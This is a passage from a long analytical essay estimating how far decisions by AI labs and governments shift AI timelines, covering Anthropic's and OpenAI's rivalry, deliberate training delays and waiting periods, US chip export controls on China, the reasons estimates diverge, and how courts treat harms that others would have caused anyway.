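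Epoch AI measured faster progress from April 2024, a month after Claude 3 came out. A month is too short for a rival to have trained a better model in response, so the timing doesn't show that Claude 3 caused the acceleration.

### Coding tools and influence in both directions

The rivalry became more direct once OpenAI began competing for Anthropic's business customers. In late 2025 Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. OpenAI then focused more on business software and moved resources to its own coding product, Codex, according to Daily Sabah. Competition over coding tools may matter more for advanced AI than an early chatbot did, because AI companies use these tools in their own research. If Anthropic's success led OpenAI to build a better coding tool several months sooner, OpenAI's researchers also started working faster several months sooner. Nobody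 has published an estimate of how much sooner OpenAI built its tool, and OpenAI had long had its own reasons to automate programming.

Other reactions are harder to attribute to Anthropic. Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in December 2025 and postponed work on advertising, shopping and health products to improve ChatGPT. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Orders ‘Code Red’ at OpenAI* (2025) links this to the releases of Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 threatened ChatGPT more directly, so Altman would probably have made the same decision without Claude Opus 4.5.

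Price competition could even slow AI development. In June 2026, OpenAI was considering large price cuts in case Anthropic cut its prices first, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026). Cheaper AI attracts more users, but a price war leaves both companies with less revenue to spend on research.

OpenAI has influenced Anthropic at least as much. Amodei decided to release Claude in 2023 because ChatGPT was already out. Three people told Reuters that around late 2024 he moved researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. OpenAI had already shown that such models worked, so his decision affected when Anthropic caught up but not when the first reasoning model arrived.

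Because each company reacts to the other, the shifts they caused can't simply be added. If rumours about Claude hurried the release of ChatGPT, and ChatGPT then led Anthropic to release Claude, Anthropic was itself partly responsible for the date of Claude's release. Counting ChatGPT's release as Anthropic's effect on OpenAI, and Claude's release as OpenAI's effect on Anthropic, would count some of the same months twice.

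### Would AI have advanced more slowly without Anthropic?

Critics can make a good case without relying on the Reuters account. Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion by the middle of 2024, according to Perrigo, and some of that money would probably not have gone into AI otherwise. Anthropic also gave OpenAI a strong competitor when it had few. Critics also argue that a company dependent on investors will tend to oppose any regulation that would slow it substantially, however worried its founders are.

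Anthropic's main defence is a version of the replaceability argument. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the company's decision to build a potentially dangerous technology as "a calculated bet". Anthropic believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. But even if Anthropic is right that powerful AI is coming regardless, the company could still have brought it forward by several months. Whether the bet was a good one therefore depends on whether Anthropic has done enough good to make up for the lost time.

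The company claims two main benefits, which are safety research that it could not do on weaker models and influence on other companies. In 2023 Anthropic argued that some safety methods work only on large models, and that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. It acknowledged that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called this a difficult trade-off. To support its claim of influence, Anthropic can point to its pledge not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. The pledges were voluntary, though, and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, warned Perrigo that companies could easily abandon them for profit.

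A more surprising defence is that Anthropic slowed AI down by splitting investment between competing companies. *Anthropic AI made the right call*, an essay about the Claude 3 release, argues that investors would pay a lot for a share of a monopoly but less for shares of several similar companies, which have to compete on price. Instead of investing X billion dollars in OpenAI, they might invest a third of X in each of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would cut total investment by a third. If that investment were the only input to progress and otherwise tripled every year, the reduction would delay advanced AI by ln(1.5)/ln(3) of a year, or 4.4 months. If Anthropic instead raised total investment by 10%, advanced AI would arrive about a month sooner.

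The direction of the effect therefore depends on how investors behaved, and there is little evidence that they gave Anthropic's rivals less. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of around $1 trillion in 2026, which doesn't suggest that competition from Anthropic had left it short of money. The essay's argument works better for the money Anthropic received from Google and Amazon, because they might otherwise have spent it on their own models. Even then, total investment would have stayed about the same.

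Even if both sides agreed on the number of months, they could disagree about how much those months mattered. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress but wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the few months he thinks the world gained in 2022 did little for research at the time. They matter mainly if they give researchers extra time now, when there are better models to study. The same applies to the months that critics accuse Anthropic of taking away.

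The philosopher Carlsmith defended Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written in November 2025 as he was leaving a charitable funder to help design Claude's character. He agrees with critics that Anthropic's researchers sped up AI in the past, for instance through Amodei's work on early GPT models, and he thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's future. He still considers the company good for the world in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He thinks it is unusually likely to do useful things that only leading AI companies are well placed to do, such as sharing evidence of danger and supporting the right regulation, and he expects this to outweigh its contribution to racing and shorter timelines.

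Carlsmith does not estimate how large that contribution is. His argument could still hold if the final shift in timelines were several weeks, provided the other benefits are large enough. But he is wary of counting on Anthropic to do good things that would seriously damage its business, and some of the most useful things on his list, such as advocating a pause, might cause such damage.

He also reports that he feels worse about the current AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. He warns that this comparison must account for what its employees would be doing instead, and that their concentration in one company might itself be a reason to think it does harm. Another problem with using the comparison to judge Anthropic's founding is that removing the company from the world of 2025 would not undo ChatGPT's launch or the investment that followed. If Anthropic's largest effect on timelines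 was to hurry that launch, a person could reasonably wish in 2021 that nobody would found the company and be glad in 2025 that it exists. The person who answered the three-to-five-month estimate changed his mind in a similar way. In mid-2022 he was considerably more worried that a careful AI company would speed up the field than he was after ChatGPT came out, when he thought one more competitor would speed it up much less.

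## How much delay can restraint and export controls claim?

Companies and governments also claim to have slowed AI down. Crediting them with a delay requires a baseline, just as blaming them for speeding AI up does. Being replaceable weakens the credit a company deserves as much as the blame. If one company holds back while a rival does the same work, advanced AI may arrive no later.

### Publishing late

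The mildest kind of restraint is to delay publishing finished research. Ben Cottier, who studied the models that followed GPT-3, estimated that OpenAI could have had its GPT-3 paper ready four months before it appeared in May 2020, and that DeepMind could have published its Gopher paper nine months sooner than it did. Both developers were partly trying to delay wide access to a powerful model until they better understood its potential harms. Cottier thinks both delays likely slowed the spread of similar models significantly.

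No other developer seems to have been about to publish a model like GPT-3, since the next one became public a year later. The four-month wait therefore seems to have delayed what others could learn. But GPT-3 already existed, so the wait did not change when the first such model arrived. It is unlikely to have set DeepMind or Google back by more than four months, and probably set them back by less, because OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, about when the GPT-3 paper could have been ready, and DeepMind had already begun building larger models.

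The nine-month delay in publishing Gopher probably made less difference. The paper could have come out in about March 2021, and between then and December other developers finished about seven comparable models without it. They already knew from GPT-3 that such models worked. DeepMind's paper would have taught them more about training large models, but it probably would not have saved them anything close to nine months.

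### How six weeks become two or three days

Anthropic's delay of November 2026 postponed both the training of a model and the news of it. According to Amodei's announcement, which StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic moved the run from November to January mainly to improve the security around the model's weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Lifland estimates that the delay will make dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later.

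Most of the six weeks disappears because research continues. Anthropic's researchers keep testing ideas with help from their best existing model. When training starts in January, they can use everything they have learned since November and probably more chips, so the late model should be better than one trained in November. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this stock of unused improvements an algorithmic overhang.

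Anthropic permanently loses only the extra progress its researchers would have made with the new model during the six weeks. Suppose the new model makes research 6% faster. In 42 days with the old model, researchers would get as much done as in 39.6 days with the new one, so they would lose 2.4 days. The AI Futures Project's simulation is far more detailed, but this example shows how a six-week delay can set research back by much less than six weeks.

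Lifland's figure may be slightly low. It covers only the training delay, and Anthropic announced other measures at the same time. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work, which should slow capabilities research.

The estimate also holds only if training would otherwise have started in November. Amodei says no safety or security incident caused the delay. But large projects often slip for ordinary reasons, such as late chip deliveries. Any time Anthropic would have lost anyway doesn't count as restraint, and outsiders can't check how much that was.

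### Waiting before using a new model

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Amodei would like a rule requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. These waits are meant to postpone the help that new models give to research, which the training delay interrupts only once.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, estimated the effect of the 14-day wait. If Anthropic trains six more generations of models before AI escapes human control, and nothing improves during the waits, the world gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. He meant this estimate to be generous, and thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate.

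| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
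| 14-day wait for each new model | Loss of control after six generations | 84 days | Häggström |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on the share of compute for capabilities research | Rapid progress driven by AI research | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

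A two-week wait before every model causes more delay than a six-week training delay, because each wait slows the research that leads to the next model. But Gould and Bostock estimate a delay of 37 days, less than half of Häggström's 84, because research continues during the waits in their simulation.

Lifland's figures for the longer wait are medians of wide distributions. They also assume, generously by Lifland's own account, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If companies could compare each model with the previous one, they could avoid the wait by improving their models in many small steps. annawang suggests comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements eventually add up and trigger the rule.

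The cap in the last row achieves more because it cuts the research itself. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a cap to slow progress immediately and waiting periods to have longer-term benefits. They would ideally combine the two.

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 14-day wait gains about a tenth of a year, and a 60-day rule about a third of a year. There may also be little time left to apply such rules. Lifland and colleagues expect that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

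### Catching up after a pause

Even a company that stopped all capabilities research for six weeks would probably lose less than six weeks, because it would have more chips when it started again. Gan's illustrative model, with its 18 months to the final milestone, can show how much less. Compute in the model doubles every six months whether or not the company is doing research. For a short pause,

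delay ≈ length of the pause × √(compute when the pause begins / compute at the milestone)

The table shows the results of adding a complete six-week stop to Gan's equation.

| When the stop begins | Delay to the final milestone |
|---|---|
| At the start | 15 days |
| After 15 months, about halfway in capability | 36 days |
| Just before the end | 42 days |

Compute grows eightfold over the 18 months, so the company can later do the research it missed during an early pause in about a third of the time. After a late pause, it has no time to catch up. If Gan's assumptions are roughly right, a six-week pause causes almost three times as much delay at the end as at the beginning.

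A company could catch up faster than this if it saved up unused hardware or ideas during the pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a government restriction on training compute would lead to rapid progress only if someone suddenly lifted or evaded it and developers could then make up most of the progress they had lost. Idle chips would make that easier, but missed experiments are harder to make up because many of them depend on the results of earlier ones.

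A lasting slowdown in compute growth, unlike a temporary pause in research, causes a delay that gets longer every year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithms as improving only as fast as compute for experiments allows, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI time horizons. In this model, AI is one year behind after two years at half speed, and two years behind after four. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will rapidly improve its own software without extra compute, in which case the restriction would cause less delay.

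### If rivals follow

One company's pause can delay the first advanced AI only until the next company builds it, unless the pause also changes what that company does. Gan's model suggests that rivals would respond weakly. When one lab adopts the slower pace that would be best for all labs together, the others slow down only part of the way, because each still gains commercially by arriving first. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab.

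In Gan's model, a rule covering all labs extends the 18 months to 69. By Gan's formula, every lab would have to cut capabilities research from 50% of its compute to about 0.06%. A four-year delay requires such a deep cut because compute grows so fast in the model.

Amodei is more optimistic that companies will imitate each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that help with hiring and require little sacrifice. But a waiting period takes research time away from a company, and according to Häggström, Amodei is not willing to adopt the 60 to 90 days without guarantees that competitors will do the same.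 So he evidently doesn't expect Anthropic's example to be enough.

Influence on rivals can also speed up AI development. Amodei admits that being the leading company makes it easier to improve safety across the industry but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic prompts other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety, and that it could still set an example from second place.

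A small chance of imitation could still matter more than anything Anthropic does alone. On Lifland's figures for white-collar work, a 10% chance that its 14-day experiment leads governments to impose the 60-to-90-day rule on everyone would add 11 to 15 days to the expected delay, several times the effect of the training delay. The 10% is invented, and an estimate of Anthropic's credit can depend heavily on such a guess, just as an estimate of ChatGPT's effect depends heavily on the chance that it set off a much harder race.

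Chinese developers might slow down without choosing to. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if American companies had weaker models, Chinese companies would gain less from distillation (training their own models on the American models' answers) and would have worse algorithms and models to steal.

### How far chip controls have held China back

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These controls are meant to slow particular developers, so the natural measure is how far behind those developers are. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese developers have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, a period in which every frontier model has come from the United States.

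This seven-month gap does not measure the effect of the controls, because Epoch AI's comparison begins after the controls did and includes no earlier gap to compare it with. The Chinese company Inspur finished Yuan 1.0, a model probably as good as GPT-3, about 14 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3 and more than a year before the controls began. One model is weak evidence, but it suggests that China would have trailed somewhat anyway. But without the controls, China might also have caught up by now.

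The gap gives a rough upper limit on the delay caused by the controls. If they had delayed Chinese models by more than seven months on average, China would have been ahead of the United States without them, assuming American companies had advanced at the same pace.

Analysts can also start from compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. American companies also spend more on AI, so the controls account for only part of this gap. Estimating their effect requires guessing how much compute China would have had without them. The delay is then ln(m)/g, where m is the factor by which the controls reduced China's compute and g is the growth rate. The values in the first column below are illustrative guesses. The two growth rates are Epoch AI's figures for the compute used to train leading language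 models and for the AI computing capacity added worldwide.

| China's compute without the controls | Reduction | Delay if compute grows fivefold a year | Delay if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the American total | 1.8-fold | 4 months | 8 months |
| A third | 3-fold | 8 months | 14 months |
| Half | 4.5-fold | 11 months | 20 months |

Most of these figures exceed the seven-month ceiling. One reason is that Chinese developers get more capability from their compute, partly by using published methods and distilling American models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of its speculative figure for OpenAI's GPT-5. Yet Kimi scored 145 on the Capabilities Index in November 2025, not far below the 150 GPT-5 scored in August. If compute alone determined how good models were, a ninefold disadvantage would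 put China at least 16 months behind.

The same disadvantage could delay China more in future. Parrack argues that as AI takes over more of the research, having more chips will increasingly speed it up, because a country can use them to run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If so, the effect on Chinese models so far understates the effect on when China reaches advanced AI.

Developers' statements about the controls are useful mainly as a check. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He was well placed to know, though a founder may also prefer to blame the ban if his company is behind. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in 2025, but Nvidia loses sales because of them. Amodei wants to keep the controls, which limit some of Anthropic's competitors.

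### Which controls, and compared with what?

The start of the controls' effect is hard to date because Nvidia and its customers adapted. After the first rules, Nvidia sold Chinese companies the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower connections between chips, until the United States banned those sales in October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on about 2,000 H800s more than a year after that ban was announced. Chips bought before a ban remain useful for years, so its full effect is delayed.

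Smuggling weakens the export controls. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range is too wide to determine precisely how much compute the controls kept out of China.

Better Chinese chips could later reverse some of the delay from export controls. The controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic makers, which use the revenue to develop better chips. But the Chinese government was already trying to make China self-sufficient in chips before 2022, so the controls would be responsible for only some of this progress.

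The policy also kept changing. In April 2025 the American government blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and decided that summer to allow them again. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it, so for a time China's own policy would have limited purchases even without American controls. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which can do more than six times as many operations per second as the H20. Amodei has since backed three bills meant to restrain China, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. An estimate therefore has to specify which version of the controls it covers and whether it compares them with no controls or with an earlier, looser version.

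### Delaying China without delaying AI

Even if the controls have held Chinese developers back by several months, they have probably done little to delay the first arrival of advanced AI, because American companies are ahead. They could even have brought it forward slightly. Suppose Chinese companies would have bought a tenth of the world's AI chips and American companies the rest, but the controls let American companies buy them all. American compute would then be 11% higher. If compute grows fivefold a year and determines the pace of progress, advanced AI would arrive about 24 days sooner.

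The controls might also delay the first arrival by making American companies feel less hurried. Parrack argues that the United States has a large enough lead in compute to slow down. Lifland agrees that American companies should slow down, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The controls would delay the first arrival in this way only if American companies used their lead to slow down.

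Export controls can also apply to American models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic did not choose the dates, so the withdrawal could be a natural experiment. An analyst could check how many customers moved to rivals and how many later came back.

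It would show much less about timelines, because 19 days is a short interruption. Customers losing access to a model is also different from Anthropic's own researchers losing it. Even if those researchers had gone back to older models and worked 6% slower, they would have lost only about one day of work.

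## Why do estimates for the same decision differ so widely?

Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka came to agree that ChatGPT might have added about $10 billion to AI investment. Yet Christiano thought its release brought general AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka thought 8 to 16 weeks. Other people's estimates are much further apart. Some of these gaps arise because people compare the decision with different alternatives, but large gaps would remain even if everyone used the same one.

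### Multiplying uncertain numbers

Suppose an analyst multiplies three numbers: the billions of dollars a launch brought into AI, the share of that money spent on work that matters to advanced AI, and the days saved per billion dollars of such work. The best guesses multiply to 21 days, but each guess could be too high or too low by a factor of three.

When numbers multiply, their logarithms add. If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the error in the total is the square root of the sum of their squares:

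√((ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 3)²) = 1.90, and e^1.90 ≈ 6.7

So the answer could be anywhere from 3 days to 20 weeks, which includes both Christiano's and Habryka's estimates for ChatGPT. Adding a fourth number of the same kind would widen the error to a factor of nine in either direction, making the top of the range 81 times the bottom.

The three guesses are probably not independent. Someone who believes that famous products drive progress will probably guess high on all three numbers, and a sceptic will guess low on all three, so their estimates can differ by a factor of as much as 27.

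Even two people with identical beliefs can report different figures if one gives the median and the other gives the average. If the factor of three marks a 90% range, and errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median shift is 21 days but the average is about 41, because a few very large possibilities pull the average up.

Better data on one of the numbers removes only some of the uncertainty. Even if the analyst learned exactly how much money the launch attracted, the total would still be uncertain by a factor of 4.7.

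### Would people have noticed soon anyway?

People disagree most about the pass-through, the fraction of a local shift that survives as a final shift. Christiano thought ChatGPT caused such a stir because language models had become much better than most people realised. He argued that people would have realised this eventually, and probably no later than the release of GPT-4, 104 days after ChatGPT. On this view, ChatGPT brought forward a surprise that GPT-4 would otherwise have caused.

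The gap had already lasted a long time, which is one reason to doubt that it would have closed so soon. Outsiders had been able to use GPT-3 since 2020, yet most of the public still didn't know what language models could do. Christiano thought ChatGPT's main advantages were that it was built for conversation and easy for anyone to try. Rivals could have copied both, but none had done so on a large scale. On the other hand, the models had improved a lot since 2020, so much of the gap was recent, and GPT-4 would have been hard to ignore.

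People who expect a high pass-through point to what followed ChatGPT's launch. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Users bring revenue, which pays for more compute, and publicity draws in students and investors, whose work and money attract others. Yearly deadlines could even turn a delay of a few months into a delay of a year. A company that sets its budget each January could respond to a November 2022 launch in its 2023 budget, but would have to wait for its 2024 budget to respond to a March 2023 launch. However, the largest cloud companies don't seem to have reacted that fast, since their total capital spending fell by 3% in 2023.

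The table shows how much depends on this dispute. In every row, ChatGPT made the public notice language models 104 days sooner.

| What the earlier launch changed | Final shift | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| The field did 10% more research until GPT-4 came out, and no more after that | 1 day | 1% |
| The spending boom began 104 days early, but chips and algorithms kept to their own schedule | 37 days | 35% |
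| Everything that followed happened 104 days early | 104 days | 100% |

The 10% in the first row is made up, and the extra work shrinks to about a day on the assumption that research will be eight times as fast when the field approaches general AI. In the second row, spending is assumed to grow by 70% a year. Starting that growth 104 days early makes spending 16% higher on any later date, which is equivalent to 37 days of growth in training compute if it grows 4.5-fold a year. The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 80, even though their assumptions about the launch itself are the same.

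An argument that Christiano often heard at OpenAI in its early years also implies a low pass-through. If people had started scaling up AI later, they would have had cheaper and more plentiful chips and could have caught up quickly. Christiano thinks this effect was real, but he doesn't think it justified speeding AI up.

### When the effects do not add up

Suppose two labs work on the same advance, and it arrives a year sooner than it would have without either of them. If either lab alone would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so each lab's shift is zero. If it took both labs, removing either one delays the advance by a year, so each lab's shift is 12 months. These figures correctly measure the effect of one lab dropping out, but they can't be used as shares of the year, because they add up to zero in the first case and 24 months in the second.

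The Shapley value is the usual way to get shares that add up. Each participant's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every possible order in which the participants could join, as *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) explains. With two labs, A and B, there are only two orders.

| | Either lab is enough | It takes both labs |
|---|---|---|
| Delay if only A drops out | 0 | 12 months |
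| Delay if both drop out | 12 months | 12 months |
| What A adds if it joins first | 12 months | 0 |
| What A adds if it joins second | 0 | 12 months |
| A's Shapley value | 6 months | 6 months |

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) recommends this method for judging the impact of charities and applies it to an AI example. Ten people each copy GPT-2 and release it freely, and the first release does all the damage. None of the ten made a difference individually, since the other nine would have done it anyway, but each has a Shapley value of a tenth of the damage.

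The shares aren't always equal. If one lab has an essential technique and either of two others could supply the computing power, the first lab gets eight months of the year and the others get two each.

The six months in the table are a way of dividing the year, and nobody could discover them by studying the labs more closely. Shapley derived the method from a few requirements for a fair division, including that participants in the same position get equal shares and that the shares add up to the total. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, notes that what counts as fair depends on how one defines fairness. The method also gives lab A six months both when closing it would delay nothing and when closing it would delay the advance by a year. Anyone deciding whether A should close needs to know which of these is the case.

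The shares also depend on how the participants are counted. If lab B turns out to be two companies, and the advance requires both of them and A, A's share falls from six months to four even though A did nothing differently. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity sends out reminders that get 500,000 more people vaccinated. The charity's share is 250,000 people if the government counts as one participant, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies.

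Christiano raised a related objection when Habryka first credited ChatGPT with $10 billion. He listed other things that had affected AI investment, such as Microsoft's willingness to back OpenAI, the surprising effectiveness of the Transformer and Google's decision not to scale up language models aggressively. He argued that if each had an effect as large as Habryka claimed for ChatGPT, together they would explain far more variation than there was. His later point about variances answers most of this objection, but the objection still limits very large claims. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, it can have a hundred independent causes that each move it by $10 billion in either direction, but only four that each move it by $50 billion.

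Dividing up the variance works only if the causes are independent. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this point about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, first published in 1974). He writes that if two men each lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd.

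Dividing the variance in an outcome among its causes, instead of dividing the outcome itself, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a $100 billion boom in AI investment requires both a hit product and cheap money, which occur independently. If hits come half the time and money is cheap nine times in ten, hits account for 82% of the variance and cheap money for only 9%, with the rest due to the combination. If hits come nine times in ten and money is cheap half the time, the two percentages swap. The boom requires both in either case, and the percentages mainly show which was less common.

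### Every lab reacts to the others

When treating one subject changes the outcome for another, which statisticians call interference, comparing treated subjects with untreated ones can give badly wrong answers. Most drug trials don't have this problem, because one patient's pill has no effect on other patients.

Suppose a launch helps Heron, the invented lab, finish its next model four months sooner, and alarms its only rival into finishing three months sooner. An analyst who measures the launch's effect by comparing the two labs would find a gain of one month, even though both models arrived at least three months early. If the launch had instead drawn staff away from the rival and slowed it by two months, the analyst would find a gain of six months, even though Heron still finished only four months sooner.

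Interference between labs can occur even when a lab keeps its model private. Anthropic had released nothing in November 2022, when rumours of its chatbot apparently led OpenAI to hurry the launch of ChatGPT. An analyst can avoid this problem by treating the whole field as a single subject, but then has nothing to compare it with, because there is no second AI industry in which ChatGPT wasn't launched.

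Interference also means that a launch has no fixed effect. The same product could set off a race if rivals aren't already racing, but change nothing if they are. Two analysts may therefore disagree about a launch's effect because they make different assumptions about its rivals, even if they agree about everything the company itself did.

### Hardware or conviction?

Estimates also differ because people hold different theories of history. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives lead humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. They point to simultaneous inventions, such as the aluminium smelting method that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult each discovered in 1886, and to the cities, irrigation and bureaucracies that the Aztecs and the Spanish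 developed separately. They also estimate that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate jobs, so they have an interest in concluding that someone will do it anyway.

Even if they are right, their argument allows for large shifts, because they accept that people can delay a technology and claim only that nobody can prevent it. Isolated societies invented many of the same things, but often at very different times. Writing, for example, appeared in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years after it appeared in Mesopotamia. Two years is also a long time compared with most estimates for ChatGPT. And because OpenAI itself trained GPT-4, the gap doesn't show how long the world would have waited without OpenAI.

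Gwern takes the opposite view in *Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay begun in 2020. Gwern argues that Google and DeepMind could have built GPT-3 but lacked "the courage of their convictions", because they did not believe that making simple networks larger would lead to general intelligence. Gwern expected DeepMind to spend another decade or two on its own approach, working out the brain's abilities piece by piece. Gwern also proposed testing this view by watching whether other organisations followed. By late October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, nobody had announced a comparable model even a tenth as large.

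But DeepMind finished training Gopher only about two months after that, so Gwern had underestimated DeepMind's interest. Google took much longer, which fits Gwern's account better. The test therefore supports neither extreme.

One of Gwern's critics argued in August 2020 that companies would keep building bigger models because bigger models worked better, without believing in any grand hypothesis. The critic accepted, though, that this might take a few years longer. Gwern answered that a delay of a few years decides who gets there first. They disagreed more about whether the delay mattered than about how long it would be.

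The two theories fit together if hardware determines how fast an idea gets cheaper and conviction determines who will pay for it early. Suppose the price of a given training run falls by a factor d each year, the boldest lab will pay W for it, and the next boldest will pay only w. The second lab waits until the price has dropped to w, so

shift = ln(W/w) / ln(d) years

The fall in cost from $12 million for GPT-3 to $1.7 million for Meta's copy about two years later implies that d is about 2.7. At that rate, being willing to pay twice as much as anyone else brings a model forward by eight months, and ten times as much brings it forward by 28 months. If everyone is willing to pay the same amount, the shift is zero. Conviction should therefore have mattered more in 2020, when few people would bet millions on a language model, than in 2026, when several companies spend tens of billions a year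 on AI. Someone can consistently believe that a few stubborn people made GPT-3 arrive much sooner and that the latest model made almost no difference to timelines.

Gwern describes how researchers were treating GPT-3's success as boringly predictable within two years of its release, so their later recollections are poor evidence of how obvious the bet on GPT-3 was in 2020.

### What evidence could settle

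Company records from late 2022 could greatly narrow the disagreements about local shifts by showing whether OpenAI planned to wait until March and how close Google was to releasing a chatbot.

Records could also help settle part of the pass-through dispute. If investors' memos from early 2023 show that they justified new spending by what the models could do, GPT-4 would probably have prompted the same spending a few months later. If investors mostly cited the fear of falling behind competitors, the timing of ChatGPT mattered more. Hiring data could show how many new AI researchers came from other fields. Converting the added money and researchers into days of change in AI timelines is harder, because the result depends on how fast research will be going when advanced AI is close. Those estimates should improve as researchers measure how much AI speeds up research instead of assuming it.

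Researchers could test the theories of history by listing many AI techniques, estimating when each first became affordable, and finding out when someone first seriously tried it. The list would have to include techniques that sat unused for years, or it would make progress look more inevitable than it was. If most techniques were seriously tried within a few months of becoming affordable, it would be hard to believe that a single lab shifted timelines by much.

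Evidence will probably do little to settle whether ChatGPT had a 5% or a 0.5% chance of setting off a much more intense race, because we can observe only one history. And if several labs together brought AI forward by a year, no evidence can show whether one lab's share of that year is zero, six months or twelve. Analysts can at least avoid arguing about shares by reporting how much later AI would have arrived if each lab had dropped out on its own, and if all of them had dropped out together.

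## How do courts treat a harm that others would have caused anyway?

Courts can't leave open who is responsible for a harm that others would have caused anyway, because somebody has to pay for the loss or bear it. Judges have dealt with such harms for more than a century, mostly in disputes over fires, drugs and asbestos. Their rulings show what someone suing an AI developer would have to prove.

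Courts usually start with the "but for" test, which requires a claimant to show that the injury would probably not have happened without the defendant's wrongful act. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, an English case from the 1960s, a night watchman went to hospital vomiting after drinking tea that contained arsenic. The doctor on duty would not see him, and he died a few hours later. His widow lost her claim because he would have died even with proper treatment.

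Like any estimate of a shift, the test compares what happened with a baseline, but here the law sets the baseline. The judge asked what would have happened if the doctor had been careful, not if there had been no hospital. Someone suing a lab over a careless launch would likewise have to compare it with a careful launch, not with a world where the lab never existed.

### Two fires and one house

The but-for test fails when two fires merge and burn a house that either would have burned alone. Each person who started a fire can argue that the house would have burned anyway, so under the test the owner gets nothing from either of them.

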